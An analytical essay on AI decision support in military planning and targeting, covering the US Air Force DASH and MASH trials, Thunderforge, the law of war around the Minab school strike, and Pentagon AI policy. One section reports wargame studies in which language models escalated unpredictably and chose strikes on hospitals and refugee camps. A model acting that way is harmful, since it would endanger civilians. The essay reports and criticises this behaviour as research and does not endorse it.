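Before the strike on Minab, a reviewer could have established that the building was a school. But a commander approving a plan for tomorrow's fighting can check much less. The plan may depend on a bridge still standing, an enemy battalion staying where it is and a tanker aircraft arriving on time, and nobody will know whether these assumptions hold until the plan is under way.

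### How software produces a course of action

Military staffs plan in four stages. They work out what the mission requires, develop several courses of action, test each one against what the enemy is likely to do, and choose one. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes a design that would automate all four stages. The paper reports no trial of the design, but it is a useful guide to the steps. In one of its examples, a battalion has to secure a hill and a road.

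1. A language model reads the order from the higher headquarters and picks out the assigned task, its purpose and any constraints, such as a river across the route. It also infers tasks that the order leaves unstated, for example that the battalion must secure the road before it can take the hill.
2. Software builds a map of the terrain and the enemy. Solid lines mark units that somebody has observed. Dashed lines mark units whose positions a model has guessed from enemy doctrine, which puts command posts on high ground and artillery behind hills.
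3. The software combines the available units, routes and times into candidate plans.
4. A wargame program simulates each plan against the enemy's most likely plan. For large formations, it reduces each unit to a symbol on a grid with a number for its combat power.
5. The software ranks the plans by probability of success, expected losses and reliability, and explains where each one gains or loses its advantage.

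Developers can generate the candidate plans with a search program or a language model. A search program tries combinations and discards those that break a rule. There are 3.6 million ways to assign ten aircraft to ten targets, one to each, and choosing routes, tankers and times adds many more combinations. Programs for large problems therefore take shortcuts that find a good plan without trying every one. A language model writes a plan directly. It can handle a loosely worded order, but its plan is not guaranteed to stay within the fuel limits, so another program or a person has to check it.

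Simulating each plan only against the enemy's most likely plan can put the wrong one first. Suppose the battalion has two options, with these chances of success:

| | Enemy stays on the hill (60% likely) | Enemy counter-attacks along the road (40% likely) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the hill with everything | 80% | 20% | 56% |
| Attack with less and guard the road | 65% | 60% | 63% |

The all-out attack looks 15 points better than the cautious plan against the most likely enemy plan, but the cautious plan is 7 points ahead when the counter-attack is also counted.

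Simulators also make errors, and these do more damage as the number of plans grows. Suppose every plan has a true 60 percent chance of success, and the simulator's estimates are typically off by 10 points, up or down. On average, the best-scoring of 10 plans will then appear to have a 75 percent chance, and the best-scoring of 1,000 a 92 percent chance, because the software picks the plans that the simulator overrates most. A staff can guard against this by running the top few plans through a second simulator built by other people. A plan that scored well only because of the first simulator's errors will usually drop back to about 60 percent.

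### Why a plan is harder to check than a label

A plan is harder to check than a label such as "launcher", which an analyst can compare with the picture and troops may later check against the wreck. There is often no single right plan. Two experienced officers can prefer different plans for good reasons, and the result also depends on the enemy and on luck. A plan with a 60 percent chance of success may fail and still have been the best one available. Nobody carries out the rejected plans, so nobody learns whether they would have done better.

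Plans also have many parts. If a plan contains 40 details and each has a 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is about one in three. Some of these mistakes are discovered only when the plan is carried out, for example when a bomber reaches the refuelling point an hour before the tanker.

Given correct data, reviewers can use a program to check beforehand whether each aircraft has enough range, whether its crew is qualified and whether two flights need the same airspace at the same time. The program can't establish whether the enemy will react as simulated or whether the objective is worth the expected losses. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on those two questions and leave the other checks to the program.

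### The DASH trials of 2025

The US Air Force has published figures from a series of trials in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). After the first trial, in summer 2025, it claimed that AI had made planning seven times as fast with no more mistakes than people made, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

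In DASH 2, six companies and an in-house military team had two weeks to build tools that choose the best available weapon system for a target. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI produced ten in "roughly eight seconds". Some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Claude said the errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather.

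Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favourable to the software, reporting that its accuracy was "on par with human performance". Both accounts could be true, because the staff's plans may have contained just as many errors. Neither gives an overall error rate. Henley says a single adjustment to one tool would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90, but the higher figure seems to be an estimate.

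Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, about 90 of the 300 would be invalid. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours for a single problem. In practice the officer would look at only the first few, so the choice would largely depend on how the software ranked them.

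The final demonstrations compared people working alone with people using the tools, which is the right comparison for decision support. But the eight seconds covers only the software's running time, not the time needed to check its plans. If an officer needs three minutes to check each plan, checking ten takes half an hour, whereas the staff wrote their three plans in only 16 minutes.

DASH 3 followed in September 2025, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems ranged from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 percent of which were "viable and tactically valid". AI systems could produce plans in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable.

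The Air Force evaluated the plans itself. The published accounts omit its criteria for a viable plan, the number of plans it scored and the other tools' results. The headline comparison is therefore between the best of several tools and people in general. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with people in general, or the best tool with the best human team.

It is also unclear how far people and AI competed. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* describes a contest, while Henley describes operators working with the developers and building on the AI's drafts. Either way, the 97 and 48 percent figures compare AI plans with human ones. Neither figure measures how good a plan is after an officer has corrected an AI draft, which is how the Air Force intends to use these tools.

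Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, gave Breaking Defense several reasons why people did badly. The organisers deliberately put them under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and under pressure people forgot or misremembered what they had read. The company with the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and reworked the written guidance so its software could use them. In a war, somebody would have to repeat that preparation whenever the documents changed.

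The result still matters because real staffs also face unfamiliar problems and forget things under stress. It is good evidence that software can apply a short, well-prepared set of documents more reliably than people who have just read them, but much weaker evidence that software would outperform an experienced staff planning a familiar kind of operation.

The trial may also have missed the kind of error that Claude described. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. A tool could probably handle a closed airfield and still choose a sensor that can't see through cloud.

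Even when 97 percent of plans are workable, there is about a one-in-four chance that a set of ten includes at least one that would not work. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the AI's plans as "80% solutions" and said this increased her trust in the system. Her increased trust is reasonable if officers keep looking for the missing 20 percent, but automation bias makes them less likely to look as the plans improve. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out.

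### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in a two-week trial called MASH. The first recommended possible actions against a target, the second ranked the means of carrying them out, and the third added supporting forces. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that in each simulation the three tools came from different companies. Linking the tools saves people from carrying results from one to the next, but errors accumulate. If each tool is right 90 percent of the time and needs correct input from the one before, the chain is right only 73 percent of the time.

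In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), one captain said that a week earlier the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour to complete one tasking, and that with the tool they could complete five or six. The team had also had a week's practice by then, which would probably have made them faster even without the tool.

The operators were also the expert evaluators, and the developers sat directly behind them, changing the software in response. This is a good way to improve a tool, but it doesn't measure performance well because the evaluators were judging something they had helped to design. Henley reports more and better courses of action in the second week, but gives no figure for how many would have worked. In early July the Air Force was still analysing the data.

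Another DASH trial that month was better designed to measure what the software adds. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the trial compared baseline runs with runs in which crews used the companies' tools. The rules of engagement could change partway through, and Ohlund said the trials were moving towards ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer".

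That is much closer to real planning, but the account includes no results for speed or accuracy. Timing each step would not show whether a crew had handled an ambiguous problem well, so the Air Force could ask experienced officers to judge the plans without telling them which came from AI.

### Thunderforge and AI wargames

The Pentagon's Thunderforge project applies AI agents to much larger plans, such as a campaign across a region. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that in March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, gave Scale AI a prototype contract that also includes software from Anduril and Microsoft. The US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were due to receive the system first. Defense One (2025) lists its intended uses as developing campaigns, allocating resources across a region and making strategic assessments.

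Thunderforge also has several agents examine a war plan in parallel, across different military domains, and flag weaknesses that the planners may have overlooked, according to beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. According to Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, the command also planned to use Thunderforge in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy.

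Criticising plans is probably a safer job for AI than writing them. A planner loses only a few minutes to a mistaken criticism, but a mistaken plan may end up in an order. The people who wrote the plan also understand it well enough to judge whether the criticism is fair. The main risk is that they rely on the AI to find weaknesses and stop looking for them themselves.

Evidence that Thunderforge works is thin. *Media Monitor* (2026) repeats a claim that planning teams finished mission analysis 36 percent faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. It credits the test to an unnamed leading defence research organisation, and the claim appears alongside an account of a Scale AI e-book.

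Scale AI's advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, applies the 36 percent figure to "strategic and operational planning time". But a 36 percent saving in mission analysis, the first of the four planning stages, reduces total planning time by only 9 percent if that stage takes a quarter of it. The study would be worth publishing because it used control groups, which are the right way to test such a tool.

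The Air Force is also putting AI into its wargames. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) describes a March 2026 wargame that used a new AI-enabled system and in which more than 150 people took part. In November Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's studies and analysis, said the department plans to use the same AI tools to explore courses of action for both its own side and the simulated enemy.

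Using the same tools for both sides of a wargame is convenient, but the simulated enemy may then behave too much like the planners. A plan could do well against it because both sides share the same blind spot. In *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026), Niewood acknowledged that adversaries may think differently and said that the Air Force is working with intelligence agencies to understand how they might use AI. That work is particularly important in the case of China, which has not recently fought a major war that planners could study.

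### A faster air tasking cycle

The 72-hour cycle for planning a day of air strikes shows which parts of a plan suit software best. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco go through it stage by stage:

| Stage | Hours before the flying day starts | What software could do | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set objectives | 72 to 60 | Outside the proposal | Give guidance |
| Choose and rank targets | 60 to 36 | Keep one current list for every command | Decide which targets matter |
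| Match weapons to targets | 48 to 18, together with scheduling | Gather data on weapons, aircraft and crews | Plan each mission |
| Schedule the aircraft | 48 to 18, together with matching | Produce a schedule in minutes | Review and adjust it |
| Write the orders | 18 to 12 | Generate the documents | Approve them |

Planners settle the target list 36 hours before the flying day starts. Adding a target later means taking an aircraft from another mission, which may then need a different tanker or escort, and so on through the plan. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks was frustrated at having to wait three or four days to hit a couple of dozen existing targets that had just become priorities.

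Scheduling now takes roughly 12 to 18 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could cut this to a few hours, including review, because parcel companies already solve the same mathematical problem every day. A schedule is also the easiest part of the plan to check, since a program can confirm that no aircraft is in two places at once. They don't expect software to plan individual missions reliably, and would leave that to experienced people.

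Parcel companies know where every van is and who can drive it, while Air Force squadrons often keep the equivalent details about aircraft and pilots in their own files. Suppose a target needs four missiles, and a squadron has two available pilots and two F-35s that can carry two missiles each. If the software has no data on whether those pilots are qualified to use the missile, it may produce a plan that the squadron can't carry out, and planners would learn this only by checking with the squadron. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco therefore see access to data as a bigger obstacle than writing the software.

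If scheduling took 3 hours instead of 15, commanders would gain 12 hours. They could close the target list later and act on fresher intelligence, or keep the deadline and spend the time on review. However, a target added 24 hours before a strike leaves less time for vetting than one added 36 hours before. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders may also be tempted to cut the time and staff for difficult judgements just because the other steps have become faster.

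A single shared list would make the process safer as well as faster. If intelligence shows that a target is a clinic and one planner moves it to the no-strike list, another planner using yesterday's spreadsheet may still send an aircraft there. A shared list would remove that risk, though it would also spread a wrong entry to everyone at once.

### Language models in simulated crises

A commander or government in a crisis may want advice on whether to strike at all. Researchers have studied such advice by having language models play countries in wargames. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put eight simulated countries into a series of crises, with a language model making each country's decisions, and scored how far the models escalated. All the models escalated to some extent, in ways that were hard to predict.

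*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted that experiment to measure legal and moral risk. Six fictional countries faced an air conflict over 14 turns. In each turn, every country chose three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. The strikes included five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces. The same model played all six countries in each simulation, and each model played 30 simulations.

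| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes on civilian targets per simulation | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Simulations with at least one such strike | 67% | about a third | 17% |
| Strikes on dual-use targets per simulation | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |

The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilian targets. The list plainly identified the hospital as a hospital, so these were choices rather than mistakes of identification. Strikes on dual-use targets can be lawful, depending on the military gain and the expected harm to civilians.

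Each simulation had 252 choices (six countries, three actions per turn, 14 turns), so a program choosing at random would have struck civilian targets about 42 times per simulation. All three models clearly avoided such strikes most of the time, but an adviser that only usually avoids striking hospitals is still unacceptable.

Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use strike an expected number of civilian deaths, taken from past attacks: 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that asks a model a single question could miss this change.

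However, the average can be lower for a model that would be expected to kill more people. A model that hits only one hospital scores 210, while one that hits the same hospital and ten bridges scores about 24. Total expected deaths would be a better measure.

The experiment has other limits, most of which Drinkall acknowledges. Half of the listed actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression. Different instructions might have changed the results, and no human players faced the same crises for comparison. The models also acted without a commander to overrule them.

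Drinkall concludes that choosing a model for military planning means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. The gap between Llama and Gemini in the number of civilian strikes supports this, but GPT-4o did not differ reliably from either. The region of the crisis made little difference to the number of civilian strikes.

Newer models have replaced all three, so the method is now more useful than the scores. Military versions may also behave differently from public ones. Scale AI, for example, adapted an earlier Llama model for military planning, and the extra training could have made it more or less careful about civilians. The only way to find out is to run the test on the version that officers will use.

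More recently, researchers have had versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini play opposing national leaders, and have used them to explore scenarios based on the Iran-Israel conflict. Park and colleagues read these studies as evidence that current models can respond to an opponent and weigh the risk of escalation. That makes the models more useful in a wargame, but it doesn't establish that their advice is good, because nobody knows how the real crisis would have gone if leaders had followed it.

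Other benchmarks ask a model separate questions instead of playing out a crisis. Scale AI's benchmark uses 400 expert-written diplomatic scenarios to measure preferences such as escalation or cooperation. A 2025 benchmark by Mavi and colleagues gives models unlawful targeting orders and counts how often they refuse. Refusing an obviously illegal order is necessary, but Drinkall points out that it is little evidence of how a model would handle dual-use cases, where a lawyer would have to weigh the harm.

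A military could block its software from proposing strikes on anything in a protected category. This rule would have prevented every civilian strike in Drinkall's simulations, but in a real war it would work only if the data were correct, and the data were wrong in Minab.

### How the list of options shapes the decision

Ohlund says that the Air Force wants software to give the right commander the "highest quality menu of decisions". A menu is most useful when its options differ in more than detail. Ten plans for bombing a bridge with different aircraft and tankers amount to one option for a commander who could also block the road, wait for the enemy to cross or save the bridge for friendly troops. The count of solutions in DASH 2 doesn't show how many differed in this way.

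The MASH tools start with a target and look for ways to act against it. As the Air Force describes them, none assesses whether the target is worth attacking, so a person will probably have to add the option of leaving it alone. A commander who is short of time may not think of that option when the screen already shows ten workable plans.

Drinkall cites Emery's 2021 hypothesis that abstract computer wargames encourage escalation because they hide the death and suffering war causes. A ranked list of AI-proposed plans that shows casualties only as a percentage could similarly encourage a commander to escalate, though Drinkall's experiment did not test this.

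Nguyen said the AI's plans gave the team "a solid starting point to build from". Editing a draft is usually faster than writing one, but the staff will probably keep the draft's basic idea, such as which direction to attack from, and improve only the details. If the basic idea is wrong, these edits will make the plan look more polished without fixing it.

Outlining a plan before opening the software's list of options would help, but there is hardly time for it when new options arrive within seconds, as intended for the tool described in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026). The display then has to help instead, for example by grouping near-identical plans and always including the option to wait.

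It could also state which assumption the ranking depends on. In the battalion example, the all-out attack is the better plan only if the chance of a counter-attack along the road is below about 27 percent. A commander who sees that figure can ask the intelligence staff to look for signs of a counter-attack, such as tanks gathering behind the hill, before choosing a plan.

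## What law and policy require of the human decision-maker

A commander who takes a target or a plan from an AI system has the same legal duties as one who worked it out on paper, because the law of war applies to the attack however the staff prepared it. The main written rules on attacks are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States, Israel and Iran never joined. In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Boothby (2026), a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, nevertheless considers the treaty's central targeting rules binding on all three states.

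States agree that this law covers decision support as well as autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) write in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, that states also broadly accept that people may rely on machines for part of the work, within limits. States have not agreed on those limits, which probably differ from one duty to another.

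### Three duties in attack

Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time. If a detector correctly identifies a missile launcher in open war, the launcher is almost certainly a military objective. Correctly identifying a bridge or a warehouse is much weaker evidence, because its status depends on what the enemy is currently using it for.

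The gap between the legal test and what a system measures is wider still for people. A civilian who belongs to no armed force or group loses protection from attack only while taking a direct part in hostilities. Lavender reportedly scored people on how closely their phone habits and contacts resembled those of militants, which does not establish that they were taking a direct part in hostilities.

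The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate the harm. For example, it might predict six civilian deaths from a daytime strike on a command post and one from a smaller bomb at night. The night strike is clearly better, but the estimate can't show whether one death is excessive for the advantage of destroying that command post, because the law doesn't set how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. A developer who built such a number into the software's ranking of attack options would be making a judgement that the law leaves to the commander.

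Such an estimate also depends on the target's label. If the software lists a building as a barracks, it may treat everyone inside as a soldier and count only civilians in nearby houses. The predicted civilian deaths for a school wrongly listed as a barracks could therefore be zero.

The third duty is to take precautions. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. AI can help most with this duty, since it can compare pictures, search public records and suggest a smaller bomb. A person still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough and stop the strike if it isn't. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan,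 so better verification could prevent much of this harm.

### When the target's status is in doubt

If there is doubt about whether a school or a house serves a military purpose, the Protocol requires attackers to presume that it does not. *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) explains that the Pentagon accepted a version of this rule in 2023, when it amended its Law of War Manual to recognise a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Kumar works for Human Rights Watch, which has investigated the Minab strike.

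The law sets no percentage at which doubt ends. But an officer may mistake the share of launchers a detector finds for the chance that a flagged object really is a launcher. The officer may then see no doubt when there is a lot, and so never apply the presumption of civilian status.

A target list can also reverse the presumption in practice. Once a building is on the list, a reviewer tends to ask whether anything shows that it has stopped being military, although the legal question is whether current information shows that it is military. Software that highlights changes since the last review would help answer the reviewer's question rather than the legal one, and it would miss a building that was wrongly listed from the start.

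Governments also differ on how much information an attacker must seek. Kumar reports that Australia, France, the Netherlands and others interpret the duty as requiring accurate intelligence before an attack, including where protected buildings are and how civilians live around them. The American manual requires good faith based on the information available at the time. This raises the legal question of whether the analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school was "available" to commanders who never received it. The answer matters for any force that keeps its intelligence in several systems.

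### What "feasible" means with AI

According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), a precaution is feasible if it is practicable in the circumstances, including the time, information and technical means available. AI can therefore make the duty to take feasible precautions more demanding. If software can compare 1,000 targets with public maps in an hour, a commander who has it can hardly argue that the comparison was impracticable.

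The same software can also produce so many targets that nobody has time to check them properly. A commander might then argue that a longer check was not feasible. That argument is convincing in missile defence, but it is much weaker for the first day of the Iran war because the United States chose the date. Boothby notes that the long military build-up gave planners every opportunity to consider the first day's targets very carefully.

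What is feasible also depends on rank. Kumar cites the view that a measure beyond a junior officer's authority may be feasible for a very senior commander, so the duty can extend to the top of the chain of command. A major with three minutes for each target may have done everything feasible at that rank, while the general who ordered 1,000 targets for the first day may not have, because the general could have ordered 500 targets or assigned more reviewers.

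In an article on Völkerrechtsblog, the legal scholar Natali Gbele argues that commanders must verify the AI system as well as the target, because a human decision is a poor safeguard if unreliable software has shaped the information behind it. The treaty refers only to verifying targets, so this is an interpretation, but a sensible one, since commanders already have to judge how reliable an informant is. Few commanders can test a vision model in the field, so someone else has to measure its error rates beforehand and tell them when those rates no longer apply.

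### The legal arguments over Minab

Most of the published analyses, including Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school*, conclude that the United States probably failed to take feasible precautions in Minab. *The Iranian School Strike* (Rona, 2026) calls such a breach almost certain. It is harder to determine whether anyone committed a war crime, which requires a serious violation and a guilty state of mind.

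Boothby argues that the attack would be the crime of attacking civilians only if someone intentionally directed it at civilians, with the required knowledge. Investigators must judge the planners by the information they had at the time, not by what journalists found later. Boothby also thinks Iran clearly breached its own duty by placing a school so close to a military compound. That may be right, but the attacker would still have a duty to verify the target.

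Rona, a law professor who helped draft the definitions of crimes for the International Criminal Court, concludes that the planners probably did not breach the rule of distinction if they honestly believed the building was part of the naval base. Proportionality is barely relevant, because they expected no civilian harm there. The remaining rule requires precautions, but the court's founders deliberately left a failure to take them off the list of war crimes because they thought the standard too vague. This is awkward for AI-assisted targeting, because the duty most relevant to software errors also carries the weakest criminal penalty.

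Rona tries to use American law to close the gap. That law makes it a crime to violate a 1907 rule on sparing certain buildings in bombardments. The rule lists hospitals and buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity, but not schools. Rona thinks a school in an Islamic republic could count, but a defence lawyer would dispute that.

Kumar relies on recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. More than 100 experts in the United States said in April that the strike probably broke the law of war and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. American military lawyers generally interpret "wilfully" more narrowly, as intending the result, and under the Pentagon's manual, poor military judgement alone does not breach the duty of precaution.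 The same evidence could therefore be enough for a conviction in an international court but not in an American one.

In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran adopted the recklessness argument. It found that the United States had attacked the school "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to a Reuters report in Ynet, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). The mission classed the attack as indiscriminate and found no evidence that the school had been used for military purposes. Its standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court would require. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission had written to Washington three times and received no reply.

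The finding on awareness is the weakest part of the public case. A database entry years out of date shows carelessness, but not that anyone who approved the strike knew of the risk. The mission also reported that US forces had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. That is hard to reconcile with the other accounts, in which an old entry described the building as part of a base. If the mission's report is true, somebody had looked at the site recently, and failing to notice a school would be harder to excuse. Even Rona, who thinks the strike unlawful, wrote after the UN report that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

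Reliance on AI makes it harder to prove that an officer was aware of a risk. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. An officer who believed it would do so would have been less aware of the risk, and so less reckless, than one who knew that nobody had checked. Automation bias could then serve as a partial defence. It would help senior commanders less if they knew that the software had no such function, or never asked whether it did.

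A less serious charge avoids the problem. Joseph Orenstein, in an analysis quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), prefers Article 92 of American military law, under which a prosecutor must prove that someone had a duty and culpably neglected it, but not that they meant to hit a school. Much of the evidence is presumably in the Pentagon's report. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would stay unpublished at least until after the 3 November midterm elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

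### The Pentagon's own rules

The best-known American rule on military autonomy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon rewrote in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" allows for weapons that attack without a person approving each attack. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though some defences against sudden attacks on ships and bases are exempt.

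The directive governs weapon systems, so it covers decision-support software only when that software is part of one. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that find possible targets, point them out to an operator and rank them, provided the operator chooses which to attack. Software in a missile battery that does this has to meet the directive's requirements for testing and training. Maven can do the same thing on a headquarters computer without having to meet them, because the weapon is somewhere else. This distinction makes less sense when the same platform also passes the fire order to the guns than it did when a headquarters computer only displayed a map.

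In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum in which he wrote that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. One of the memorandum's leading projects is a network of AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Völkerrechtsblog quotes his promise to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" and create an "AI-first" force. Some barriers only cause delay, but the duty to verify a target also slows things down, and an officer under pressure may find it hard to tell which barriers Hegseth meant.

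The memorandum also ordered officials to put terms allowing "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Under such a contract, a supplier cannot forbid a use that the law allows, so the gaps in the law matter more.

### The dispute with Anthropic

That policy conflicted with Anthropic's terms for Claude, a model the Pentagon was using on classified networks. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions in its contract, one for mass surveillance of Americans and one for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI can do with personal data. Pentagon officials said they had no intention of using Claude for either purpose. They objected that the government, acting under the law, should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that a private company should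 not be able to veto military operations.

Both positions are defensible. A commander can't base plans on a supplier that might object in the middle of a war, and voters can remove a government but not a company's management. But suppliers often know their product's weaknesses best, and other industries expect them to warn customers about unsafe uses. Crootof finds the warning credible because military contractors normally have a strong incentive to exaggerate what their technology can do. This argument is less conclusive than Crootof suggests, since a company can also benefit from a reputation for caution.

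The talks failed in late February 2026, just before the Iran war. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, a measure meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. Crootof calls this a punishment for speaking out. The Pentagon defended it as protection against a supplier that could restrict its product at a critical moment. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation. The Pentagon meanwhile kept replacing Claude, and by September it was about to move the last of its classified work to other models.

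The dispute had little to do with decision support. Anthropic's exceptions did not cover software that recommends a target for a person to approve, and Claude was reportedly part of Maven when the war began. Even if Anthropic had got everything it asked for, its terms would have allowed an officer to approve in 20 seconds a strike that a language model had helped prepare.

### Britain, NATO, the Red Cross and the UN

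British policy, published in 2022, rules out weapons that operate without "context-appropriate" human involvement, and the defence ministry's assurance rules apply to AI more widely. NATO adopted six principles for AI in 2021, including lawfulness, clear human responsibility, and the ability to trace how a system reached its output. An American-led declaration of 2023 on military use of AI explicitly covers decision support. These commitments are useful, but none gives outsiders a way to enforce it, and the British term "context-appropriate" is about as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate".

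The International Committee of the Red Cross wants governments to go further. Blanchard and Bruun report its warning that decision support may weaken people's ability to make the judgements the law requires in each case. The Committee also argues that software which influences how forces use weapons needs a legal review before use. The Protocol already requires such reviews for new weapons, but states have not settled whether they apply to decision aids. A review of the code alone would miss most of the problem, but a review could be valuable if it covered what the person checking the software's output sees and how long they have to check it.

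A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2016. Its mandate does not cover software whose recommendations a human must approve. The General Assembly has discussed military AI more broadly, but in June 2025 Blanchard and Bruun found no international forum dedicated to decision support.

Blanchard and Bruun set out three ways for states to discuss decision support. States could add it to the existing talks and use ten years of experience with human control, though the talks might become too broad to achieve much. They could start a separate process, which would take years and might contradict the existing talks. Or they could cover it in general discussions of military AI, where targeting might be overlooked amid discussion of logistics and maintenance. Blanchard and Bruun think any of the three is defensible and the choice will depend on what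 governments are willing to support.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments have made clearer promises about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Russia and China did not join them. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political statements rather than treaties, and they include no inspections.

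The word "informing" makes the 2022 promise the stronger one. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, people kept full control of any decision to launch, and the danger came from a computer's false warning of incoming missiles. A government could keep the 2024 promise even if an AI system assessed such a warning, rated it highly reliable and left the president six minutes to respond. To keep the 2022 promise, people would also have to be involved in assessing the warning. Even then, an officer might only forward the machine's assessment, unless the officer could check it against evidence from a separate sensor.

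### Who answers for a wrong call

Legal responsibility stays with people and states because a machine cannot bear it. It is less clear which of them could be held to account after a wrong strike.

| | How they could answer for it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Senior commander | Prosecution, if they knew or should have known that their policies would lead to unlawful deaths | A prosecutor has to link the policy to the strike |
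| Approving officer or operator | Prosecution, if they knew the order was unlawful; discipline for neglect of duty | A convincing display makes the order look lawful |
| Developer | Mostly the loss of future contracts | The US government protects its contractors from most product claims |
| State | Compensation, and a duty to prosecute its own forces | Victims rarely have a court that can hear the claim |

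Rona thinks those who set the policies behind the Minab strike face greater legal risk than whoever launched the missile. Hegseth has publicly dismissed "stupid rules of engagement", but a prosecutor would have to show that such statements led to changes that caused the strike. A prosecution is unlikely soon because neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, and the UN mission cannot bring criminal cases. By Rona's reading, American law sets no time limit for war crimes that cause death, so a later administration could still prosecute.

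Past cases suggest modest consequences. Kumar writes that after the 2015 strike on the hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, the US military found that some personnel had broken the law of war, but it imposed only minor discipline and said that the term "war crime" was usually reserved for intentional acts. The military often pays victims' families without admitting fault. The UN mission wants full compensation for the victims of the strikes on Iran, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

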